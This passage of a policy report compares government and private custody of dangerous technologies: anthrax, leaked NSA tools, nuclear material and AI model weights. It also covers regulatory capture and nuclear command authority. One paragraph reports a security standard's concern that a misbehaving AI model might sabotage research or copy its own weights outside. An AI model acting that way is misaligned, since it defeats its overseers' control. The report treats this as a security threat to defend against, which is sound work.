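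If the FBI was right, a trusted employee of a government laboratory took the anthrax, and the government needed almost seven years to identify him. During that time he helped investigators analyse the letters. A stocktake would have been little use, because the flask would have looked the same with a few drops missing. The government tightened its rules on access after the attacks. It also paid for much more research on biological threats, so more people were handling dangerous agents.

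### Hacking tools from the National Security Agency

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The most damaging tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for about five years without telling Microsoft, and warned the company only after learning that the tool had been taken. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published the tool, but many organisations had not installed it when attackers began using the tool.

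In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked 200,000 computers in 150 countries (RAND 2024) and demanded payment. Estimates of the total cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. In England, hospitals and clinics cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed in June. It began in Ukraine, spread to companies such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and cost more than 10 billion dollars, according to RAND. Western governments blamed the Russian military. Only part of this damage is due to the leak, because NotPetya also had other ways of spreading. Organisations that had ignored the fix share the blame.

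It is still not publicly known who took the tools or when. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking secret files home for about twenty years, but prosecutors never accused him of supplying the Shadow Brokers. The NSA may also have exposed some tools by using them. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of them since at least March 2016, possibly after capturing them during an American attack.

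### Material that can be counted

Uranium and plutonium are easier to look after in one important respect, because a thief has to carry them off. Accountants at a nuclear plant add the year's arrivals to the opening stock, then subtract the year's removals and the closing stock. Any remainder is called "material unaccounted for".

Some remainder is normal, because measurements are imperfect and material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. But a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent can't tell a theft of 10 kilograms from an error. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Plants therefore need guards and locked doors as well as accounting.

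The American government kept poor accounts of its nuclear material for decades. Bunn's *Beyond Crises*, a chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais's collection, reports that the government listed 2.8 tons of plutonium as unaccounted for in 1996. The figure had fallen to 2.4 tons by 2012 because workers closing down old plants had found some of the missing plutonium. The government also could not account for 3.2 tons of highly enriched uranium. Bunn thinks it very likely that nobody stole any of this material, but the records are too poor for anyone to be sure.

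He is more suspicious of NUMEC, a private company in Pennsylvania whose records in the 1960s suggested that hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium were missing. He thinks the evidence, on balance, points to senior managers who took it for Israel. At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission had no rules on how companies should guard such material and assumed they would protect it because it was valuable. But a kilogram of uranium is worth far less to its owner than the damage a bomb could do, so a company weighing only its own losses will spend too little on guards unless someone makes it spend more.

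Bunn found that both companies and the operators of government sites resisted each security improvement as unnecessary and expensive. In his account, security improved after shocks such as the 1972 attack on the Munich Olympics, then slackened as people grew complacent. A 1985 review of government nuclear sites led to 94 recommendations and about $1.5 billion of work, but within a few years budgets were falling again and security managers were issuing warnings.

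Bunn considers complacency a bigger problem than instability because, he says, none of the roughly 20 well-documented thefts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium worldwide took place amid political turmoil. His own figures complicate this a little, since ten of the 15 deliberate cases that governments had confirmed between 1993 and 2007 date from 1993 to 1995, when Russian nuclear sites were short of money after the Soviet break-up. Still, stable countries have had bad lapses. In 2007 two armed teams attacked Pelindaba, where South Africa keeps hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One team got through an electric fence and shot a worker, and both teams left without being confronted by guards.

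The thieves in the confirmed cases were usually caught with small amounts. The largest amount was just under 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about an eighth of what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Once police recover stolen uranium, the thief no longer has it, but a thief caught with a copy of a warhead design may have kept other copies.

### Who could protect an AI model?

The weights of an AI model can be copied like any other file, but their size makes them somewhat harder to steal. RAND notes that the largest models take up terabytes. If the only connection out of a data centre carried one megabit a second, sending out two terabytes would take about six months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit on the rate at which data can leave, a network cut off from the internet, and a rule that two people must approve critical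 operations.

The "SL5" in their title is the highest of five security levels that RAND defined after interviewing 32 specialists. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, while level 5 might stop the most determined efforts of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an effort to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 currently impossible and said reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, put most companies at level 2 or 3.

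According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, given how long Fuchs went unnoticed. Someone did leak the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in early 2023, within about a week of Meta giving them to approved researchers.

Governments have two advantages over companies here. They have classified intelligence about what hostile states are attempting, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers can't see it. They can also investigate their staff more thoroughly. Thiergart and colleagues propose the strongest checks they think private employers can manage, including interviews with people who know the employee, but leave open whether these checks would be enough without government help.

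Companies also worry about losing ground to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company, as with NUMEC's uranium.

But government vetting is unreliable. Fuchs, Martin and Ivins all passed it. In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. These failures don't prove that companies would do better, since states have held the secrets that foreign spies most wanted. No one has compared a government's AI laboratory with a company's, because no government is known to have one as advanced.

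Most of the recent proposals therefore combine the two. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to improve hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a complete American government takeover of AGI development, and warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

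RAND has since become more optimistic about one part of the problem. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that level 5 data centres for running finished models could be built now with proven technology. They would have few outside connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency work. Developing new models under these restrictions would be much harder, because researchers constantly change their code.

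Even perfect protection for the weights would leave the know-how exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a valuable technique can leak in a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It recommends dividing up research so that few people know all of it, much as Groves wanted to do. Against the most capable states, this could mean isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation. They would also slow the research, which is why Oppenheimer objected to Groves's plan.

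A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the building, by training a new model on its answers. This is called distillation. CNAS (2026) quotes a memorandum in which the American government accuses organisations, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. A government could prevent this by keeping its model away from the public, but then the public couldn't use it.

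Thiergart and colleagues count the AI model itself as a possible insider threat, which none of the earlier custodians had to consider. A model that did not behave as its developers intended might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights to outside computers. Many defences against foreign spies would also help against this threat, but the first draft of their standard includes none designed for it, and background checks on staff would not detect such a model.

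## What happens when the government inspects itself

The US Army learned it was shipping live anthrax only because a private company noticed. Outside correction of government mistakes shouldn't depend on that kind of luck.

When a company runs a dangerous plant, a government inspector usually oversees it and can demand records, impose fines and sometimes close the plant. When the government runs the plant, the state also writes the rules, decides which evidence is secret and chooses whether to punish a violation. The plant's manager and the inspector may answer to the same minister, and a fine only moves public money from one account to another. Companies and governments can both hide embarrassing documents, but only a government can make it a crime for an employee to publish them.

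### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the American bomb programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *History*, told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety. The NRC only regulates. The AEC had to protect the public without writing rules so heavy they would hold back the industry.

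The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its handling of one study shows how the two jobs could conflict. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven, a government laboratory, estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1964 the commission asked for an update to cover larger reactors, and the new estimate was as high as 45,000 deaths. The commission released the papers only in 1973, under pressure from critics. The estimate assumed that nearly everything would go wrong at once, so the commission could reasonably worry that publishing it would mislead people. But as a regulator it should have let outsiders examine the figure, and its job of promoting nuclear power gave it an obvious reason to withhold it.

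Congress was an unreliable check. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could inspect well, as it did in 1960 when members discovered how poorly the armed forces guarded nuclear weapons in Europe. But the committee was also one of the strongest supporters of nuclear power in Washington, and it was slow to challenge the Atomic Energy Commission on reactor safety.

During the 1960s more and more critics complained that the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should promote it and another regulate it. Congress abolished the commission, and the NRC opened in January 1975. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy, record that the rest of the old commission became a research agency, which joined the new Department of Energy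 in 1977 along with the weapons plants.

It is hard to say how much the split improved safety. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) finds that new safety requirements began to multiply around 1970, while the old commission was still in charge, and that reactors with longer licensing reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events. This suggests that strict scrutiny did some good, whichever agency carried it out.

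A separate regulator can at least stand up to an operator that belongs to the same government. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, shut down all its reactors in 1985 over safety problems and needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's agreement to restart them. One of them, Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama, stayed shut until 2007.

Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In the United States, the separation between regulator and promoter has become less complete. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, to approve some privately built test reactors without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The next month he dismissed an NRC commissioner.

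### Hanford

The NRC regulates only civilian nuclear activities, so the weapons plants continued to inspect themselves. The largest was Hanford in Washington State, which made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and about two-thirds of the plutonium for later American weapons.

In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, hundreds of times as much as escaped at Three Mile Island. They wanted to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants from a distance. People living downwind learned of it only in 1986, when the Department of Energy made thousands of pages of records public after requests from journalists and local campaigners. A later study of about 3,400 people who had grown up nearby found no sign that those with higher doses had more thyroid disease, although the researchers had to reconstruct the doses decades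 later.

The waste has been a much bigger problem. GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* (May 2026) reports that 177 underground tanks hold about 55 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste. Officials assume that 12 of the 43 tanks with a single steel wall in three groups on the western side of the site are leaking. The department expects the remaining work to cost between $364 billion and $589 billion and to last until 2086. Even the lower figure is several times what the United States spent destroying its chemical weapons. Exchange Monitor reports that the department has already spent $65 billion and now expects active clean-up to end eight years later than it estimated in 2022.

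Self-regulation is only part of the explanation. The government built Hanford in a hurry during a war, and private chemical companies of the same period also buried dangerous waste carelessly, as at Love Canal in New York. But the Department of Energy held off outside regulators longer than a private company could have. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from the hazardous waste rules Congress passed in 1976. A federal court rejected this argument in 1984, in a case about a plant in Tennessee.

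In 1989 the Department of Energy signed an agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency and Washington State that set deadlines for cleaning up Hanford. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the department for past violations at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity. Congress then changed the law so that states could impose such fines.

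The outside regulators have made Hanford's managers commit to deadlines, but have also had to keep changing them. In January 2025, after negotiations that began in 2020, the regulators agreed to let the department set some of the less radioactive waste in a concrete-like material instead of turning it all into glass. GAO has long argued that this could save billions of dollars and speed up the work. The department was supposed to choose a method by the end of 2025, but the regulators extended that deadline by six months.

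Money is the main obstacle. State officials told the Tri-Cities Business News that meeting the deadlines would take $6.15 billion in the current fiscal year, roughly twice what Hanford has been receiving. The state can enforce the agreement if the department misses a deadline, but it can't make Congress provide the money. The department also doesn't always manage its budget well. Nuclear News' *DOE nuclear cleanup costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says* (2026) reports that the combined cost of the department's clean-up construction projects had risen by more than $2 billion.

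Congress also created watchdogs with weaker powers. A safety board set up in 1988 inspects the weapons plants and publishes its advice, but it can't fine anyone. The Department of Energy also has an inspector general, who investigates it from inside and reports to both Congress and the energy secretary. Inspectors general can see secret files that outsiders can't, but the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen at once, including the Department of Energy's. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate them.

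### Secret radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body gets rid of it. Most of the patients apparently never knew they had been given plutonium. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff not to release documents that mentioned human experiments and might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

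A newsletter reported on the experiments in 1976, a magazine took up the story in 1981, and a congressional subcommittee described three decades of them in 1986, but the government did little. In 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter in Albuquerque, named several of the plutonium patients. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, then decided to open her department's files.

President Bill Clinton appointed a committee, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, to study human radiation experiments and deliberate releases of radiation between 1944 and 1974. According to the Department of Energy, he also ordered all federal agencies to search their records on the committee's behalf. The committee held public hearings, collected hundreds of thousands of pages of records and published its 925-page report in October 1995. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's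 view that the radiation itself had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failure to be honest about it.

Officials concealed some of this information to avoid embarrassment and legal liability, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), rather than to protect the country. The newspaper also reported that the agencies had broken rules on human experiments that existed at the time. The government had deliberately released radiation about 250 times near Pueblo Indian land in New Mexico, and gave full details only in 1994. The committee also considered what the government owed soldiers at bomb tests, uranium miners and Marshall Islanders exposed to fallout, the Department of Energy notes, though it did not classify them as subjects of experiments.

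The investigation reflects well on the American system, since one administration exposed the misconduct of earlier ones and Clinton apologised in public. But this came 48 years after the memo, when nearly all the plutonium patients were dead.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. According to a second-hand account from Ken Alibek, who later became a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and the next shift had started the machines without replacing it.

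The army apparently didn't tell local doctors what had happened. The doctors recognised anthrax only after an autopsy about eight days later, when people were already dying. Some victims might have lived if they had received antibiotics sooner.

Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present the meat story, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

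After the Soviet Union broke up, Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city, where they mapped where the victims had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the compound, in the direction the wind had blown that day, and farm animals had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line. Bad meat would not have caused illness in that pattern. The team published its findings in 1994 and estimated that the compound might have released less than a gram of spores.

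The compound was part of a programme that broke the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and in 1973 set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became a cover for much of the work. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty has no inspectors, unlike the one on chemical weapons, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

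Under pressure, Moscow let British and American experts visit some Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and in 1992 Yeltsin agreed to further visits. The visits stopped within a few years, and the main military laboratories never opened to foreigners. The United States has resisted inspection too. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty. American officials said the agreement would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk without catching cheats.

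The truth about Sverdlovsk came out after thirteen years, much sooner than the truth about the American experiments, but only because the regime had collapsed. Nobody inside the Soviet Union could have done what Welsome and the congressional subcommittee did. This counts against judging a custodian by its stability, because a more durable Soviet regime would probably have kept the secret longer.

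### Public and private owners under the same law

These cases show what governments can hide, but not whether public owners generally behave worse than private ones. The best evidence on that comes from the United States, where pollution laws cover thousands of public and private facilities.

In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked whether the government could regulate itself, and were pessimistic. Agencies can ask their friends in the legislature for exemptions. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam despite environmental law, but Congress then exempted the dam. Wilson and Rachal concluded that people who want strict regulation may have to favour private operation.

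*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) turned this into a testable theory, in which an owner obeys a rule if obeying costs less than breaking it. Suppose that a new filter costs $1 million, and that a company without one has a 50 per cent chance of losing $3 million in fines and business. It will buy the filter, because breaking the rule would cost it $1.5 million on average. A city-owned plant may face only a 30 per cent chance of a $2 million fine, or $600,000 on average, and no loss of customers. Its manager also has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes to pay for the filter. These invented figures show how a public plant might break a rule that a private one would obey, even if nobody at either plant is careless.

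To test this, Konisky and Teodoro used official records of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and of 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the utilities. They compared public and private facilities in the same state and year, and adjusted for factors such as size, earlier violations and local poverty.

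| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | About 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | About 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for breaking air rules | Almost equally likely | No |
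| Fine for breaking air rules | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for breaking water rules | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Public facilities did worse in all of these comparisons, but the differences are smaller than the percentages may make them seem. A public water utility had 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one, or one extra violation every fifty years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

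Ownership also isn't random. Governments may run the hospitals and waterworks that no company wants, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they could measure. Nearly all the public water utilities belonged to towns, counties and other local bodies. The federal government owned only 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the utilities, so the study provides little evidence about national governments.

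Other studies of drinking water disagree somewhat. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that public and private systems differed little after accounting for other factors, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that the detailed results show several differences. Maura Allaire and two colleagues examined 17,900 American water systems from 1982 to 2015 and reported in 2018 that private ones were more likely to comply with health rules. Most of the evidence points to a small private advantage in following routine rules.

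### Reactors that changed hands

Nuclear reactors are closer to the technologies that worry people most. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of American power reactors passed from utilities with state-controlled prices to companies that sold electricity on an open market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at reactors that moved to the open market. She compared the change at these reactors with the change at the others over the same years. If yearly incidents fell by five in the first group and by three in the second, for instance, she would attribute a fall of two to the move. This method removes nationwide trends, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace, though they did have similar safety records beforehand.

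An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's 2013 dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, covers 103 reactors. After the transfers, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 17 per cent, fires by 46 per cent, serious enforcement actions by 35 per cent and workers' total radiation exposure by a quarter. These estimates were imprecise, and some could be due to chance. But the reactors were running more of the time, so there were more opportunities for something to go wrong. Per unit of electricity generated, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 28 per cent, a result unlikely to be due to chance.

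Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so every day of shutdown costs its owner a lot of money. Utilities could often pass that cost on to their customers when prices were controlled, but on the open market the owner pays it and so has more reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. But the study found no evidence that a stronger profit motive had made the reactors less safe, even if it had not made them safer. The result may not apply elsewhere. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that the effects of similar market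 reforms on reactors' reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

The utilities that gave up the reactors were themselves private companies with shareholders, so this evidence doesn't compare state and private ownership. It is better evidence about whether seeking profit makes a closely regulated company careless. The NRC inspected all of these reactors before and after the transfers and could shut any of them down.

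### From routine violations to rare disasters

Hausman points out that nobody can directly observe the risk of a catastrophe at a reactor, so she had to count smaller events instead. Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to help much. Suppose public reactors had one meltdown in every 3,000 years of operation and private ones had one in every 6,000. If researchers watched fifty of each for twenty years, they would have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no meltdowns at all, in which case the two groups would look equally safe even though the public reactors were twice as dangerous.

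Small failures are a useful substitute for large ones in measuring safety only if both have the same causes. An unplanned reactor shutdown is a reasonable measure, because many possible meltdowns would begin with one. A late water test is a much weaker measure. A good record on everyday safety can also mislead. In April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, partly to praise its crew for seven years without a serious injury, when the rig exploded and killed eleven people.

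A high number of recorded violations may also reflect honest reporting. In France, where a state-controlled company runs the power reactors, local commissions monitor each plant. An extra 2,000 euros in a commission's yearly budget led to about 1 per cent more reported events, but did not significantly increase the care that managers took over safety. Konisky and Teodoro think regulators are probably less inclined to record violations by public bodies. If so, the true gap between public and private owners is wider than the one they measured.

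The incentives that may have helped at the reactors are also missing in many places. A power company loses income when a fault stops its reactor, but a weapons store or a pathogen laboratory has no sales to lose. Hausman warns that even at a power plant, the profit motive may not improve how used fuel is stored or how the site is guarded, since neither affects how much electricity the plant can sell.

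The US Navy is the best example of a state policing itself successfully. It has run reactors in submarines and ships since the 1950s without an NRC licence, and it reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its nuclear directors serve for eight years, much longer than most senior officers stay in a post, and have authority over everything from reactor design to crew training. The Soviet navy also policed itself and had several deadly reactor accidents. Outsiders have to take much of the American record on trust because it is secret, but GAO inspected the programme's laboratories and training sites in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies.

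## Capture by industry, by officials and by rulers

Since 1975 the American government has kept its nuclear regulator separate from the agency that promotes nuclear power. But a separate regulator can still come to serve the companies it regulates, which is the best-known kind of capture. Officials can also use a public body for their own purposes, and so can the president or dictator they answer to.

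### Why industries get the rules they want

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate it with him.

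Stigler's explanation was that the gains go to a few companies while the costs fall on everyone. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a person. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25. But the quotas were worth the equivalent of $2.5 billion in cash to the oil industry, which would pay for a lot of lobbying. A politician who opposed them would make determined enemies and win few votes. Stigler thought refiners preferred quotas to a cash subsidy because new companies would have entered the business to get a share of the cash.

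Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. He expected tighter limits in states where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed best over short distances, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. All three patterns appeared, and together they accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. He acknowledged that his other test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, gave much weaker results.

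An essay in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists five main weaknesses, starting with Stigler's habit of claiming too much. He also inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it, which is a flawed method because every rule helps somebody.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should show:

- what policy would serve the public, in terms definite enough that evidence could prove them wrong
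- that actual policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted
- that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

By this standard, a letter that scholars have often quoted as proof of capture is weak evidence, because it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railways. He predicted that the older the railway commission got, the more it would take the railways' view.

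New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the standard exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the proof is incomplete even for their best candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines. They accept that they will miss some real capture because they believe false accusations are currently more common. That may be sensible for scholars studying airline fares, but it is riskier for dangerous technologies, where missing a case may mean losing a reactor, which is worse than holding an inquiry over a false accusation.

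Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than having none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Stigler worried about companies using rules to keep out competitors, but the greater worry for safety is what Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", in which companies get the rules weakened or left unenforced.

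### The Fukushima inquiry

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out most of its electricity. Three reactors melted down because there was no power to cool them. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), almost entirely cleared itself in its own investigation, according to The National's *Fukushima was man-made disaster*. But in July 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called the accident "clearly 'man-made'".

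In the early 1990s a Japanese government safety commission considered whether nuclear plants should prepare for a long loss of all power. It asked the electricity companies to help draft reasons why they needn't, and did not require plants to prepare. By 2006 both TEPCO and the regulator knew that a large enough tsunami could cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. The company gave the regulator this figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

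Fukushima comes closer than most cases to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The public plainly needed backup power that could survive a foreseeable flood. The parliamentary commission found that the companies had lobbied against applying new safety rules to existing reactors. It also criticized TEPCO's "manipulative management culture" and its great influence over the regulators (quoted in Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, 2026). In October 2012 TEPCO admitted that it had avoided stronger precautions partly because it feared lawsuits and protests.

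The case is weakest on whether TEPCO's pressure caused the regulators' inaction, because they might have done little even without it. They had their own reason to avoid stricter rules, since new requirements would have implied that reactors they had already approved were unsafe. How clear the warning was is also disputed. In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, agreeing that they could not have foreseen such a large tsunami. A criminal conviction requires more proof than an inquiry's finding, so the court and the commission don't necessarily contradict each other.

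Japan was rich, democratic and politically stable throughout. Its regulators had the legal power to demand a higher sea wall or better-protected generators, but they relied on the industry for much of their technical knowledge.

### War plans that presidents could not check

The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials tend to seek larger budgets and often succeed because they know more than legislators about what their work costs. Armed services may also defend their doctrines, or settled beliefs about how to fight, as strongly as their budgets.

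Carpenter and Moss's questions also apply here, with the agency in place of the industry. Intent is especially hard to prove because officers usually believe that what is good for their service is good for the country.

In 1960 the United States combined its plans for nuclear war into one. A staff at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, worked out the targets. At full strength, the first version would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, even if China had stayed out of the war. David Shoup, who commanded the Marines, objected that this was not a good plan, but the United States adopted it anyway.

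Later presidents asked for smaller nuclear attack options, and in 1974 Richard Nixon signed an order requiring them. But Strategic Air Command still wrote the detailed war plan and showed civilian leaders mostly summaries, so they could not check whether it matched their instructions. In 1989 Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, backed a thorough review by Franklin Miller, a civilian official. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020), Miller's team found that the planners had aimed 69 warheads at a single missile-defence site near Moscow, and that the plan could meet the president's aims with thousands fewer weapons.

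A long target list suited Strategic Air Command because it justified buying more bombers and missiles, but that doesn't prove the planners padded the list on purpose. The sociologist Lynn Eden studied why they calculated the damage from blast but left out the damage from fire, which made each bomb look less destructive and so increased the number they seemed to need. She traced the omission to habits and expertise that the Air Force had built up since the Second World War, not to a scheme for a bigger budget.

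If Eden is right, that part of the problem was not strictly capture. The distinction would have mattered little to a president in a crisis, who still wouldn't have known what he was ordering. Bruce Blair's account of the Minuteman launch codes is clearer evidence of intent, because the officers who kept the codes set to zeros would have known they were defeating a safeguard.

### The president's sole authority

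American law and practice let the president order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. This began partly as a protection against the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman barred further atomic bombing without his express order. The arrangement keeps generals from starting a nuclear war on their own, but nobody can veto a president's decision to start one.

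An officer carrying a briefcase of attack options stays near the president. The president can consult advisers but doesn't have to. To order an attack, he identifies himself with a code, and a military command centre sends the order to the crews. The defence secretary has no legal power to block it. In each underground launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers must act together. But any two of a squadron's five centres can launch all fifty of its missiles, so a single crew that refused would not stop the attack.

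Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have questioned an order he thought illegal. Asked what would have happened next, he said he didn't know. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

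The best-known attempt to restrain a president took place in the summer of 1974, when, by several accounts, Nixon was drinking heavily and in distress as impeachment approached. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military leaders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unusual order from the White House.

How far Schlesinger went is uncertain. No written instruction has surfaced, and the first newspaper reports, which appeared within weeks of Nixon's resignation, were about military orders in general rather than nuclear weapons. Schlesinger was also one of the main sources for the story, which flatters him. Nobody knows whether commanders would have obeyed him, because Nixon never gave an order that would have tested this.

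If the story is true, Schlesinger may have made the country safer, but he did so by taking a power the law didn't give him. An official with worse judgement could have used the same method to obstruct a sane president. Relying on brave subordinates to stop a bad ruler therefore risks capture by officials.

To recognise capture by a ruler, one can identify who could lawfully stop an order and check whether the ruler is replacing those people with loyalists or removing their powers. A president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons isn't capture in itself, since the country chose it openly and for a public purpose. But it means that a president who wanted to misuse the weapons would have very few legal checks to remove.

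In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman proposed that, before a US president's order to use nuclear weapons could be carried out, the defence secretary should have to confirm that it was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. The requirement would not apply if the country was already under nuclear attack, so it would cause little delay when speed mattered most. But the president chooses both officials, so the requirement would work better against a sudden impulse than against a president who had spent years filling the government with loyalists.

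### Democratic decline in nuclear-armed states

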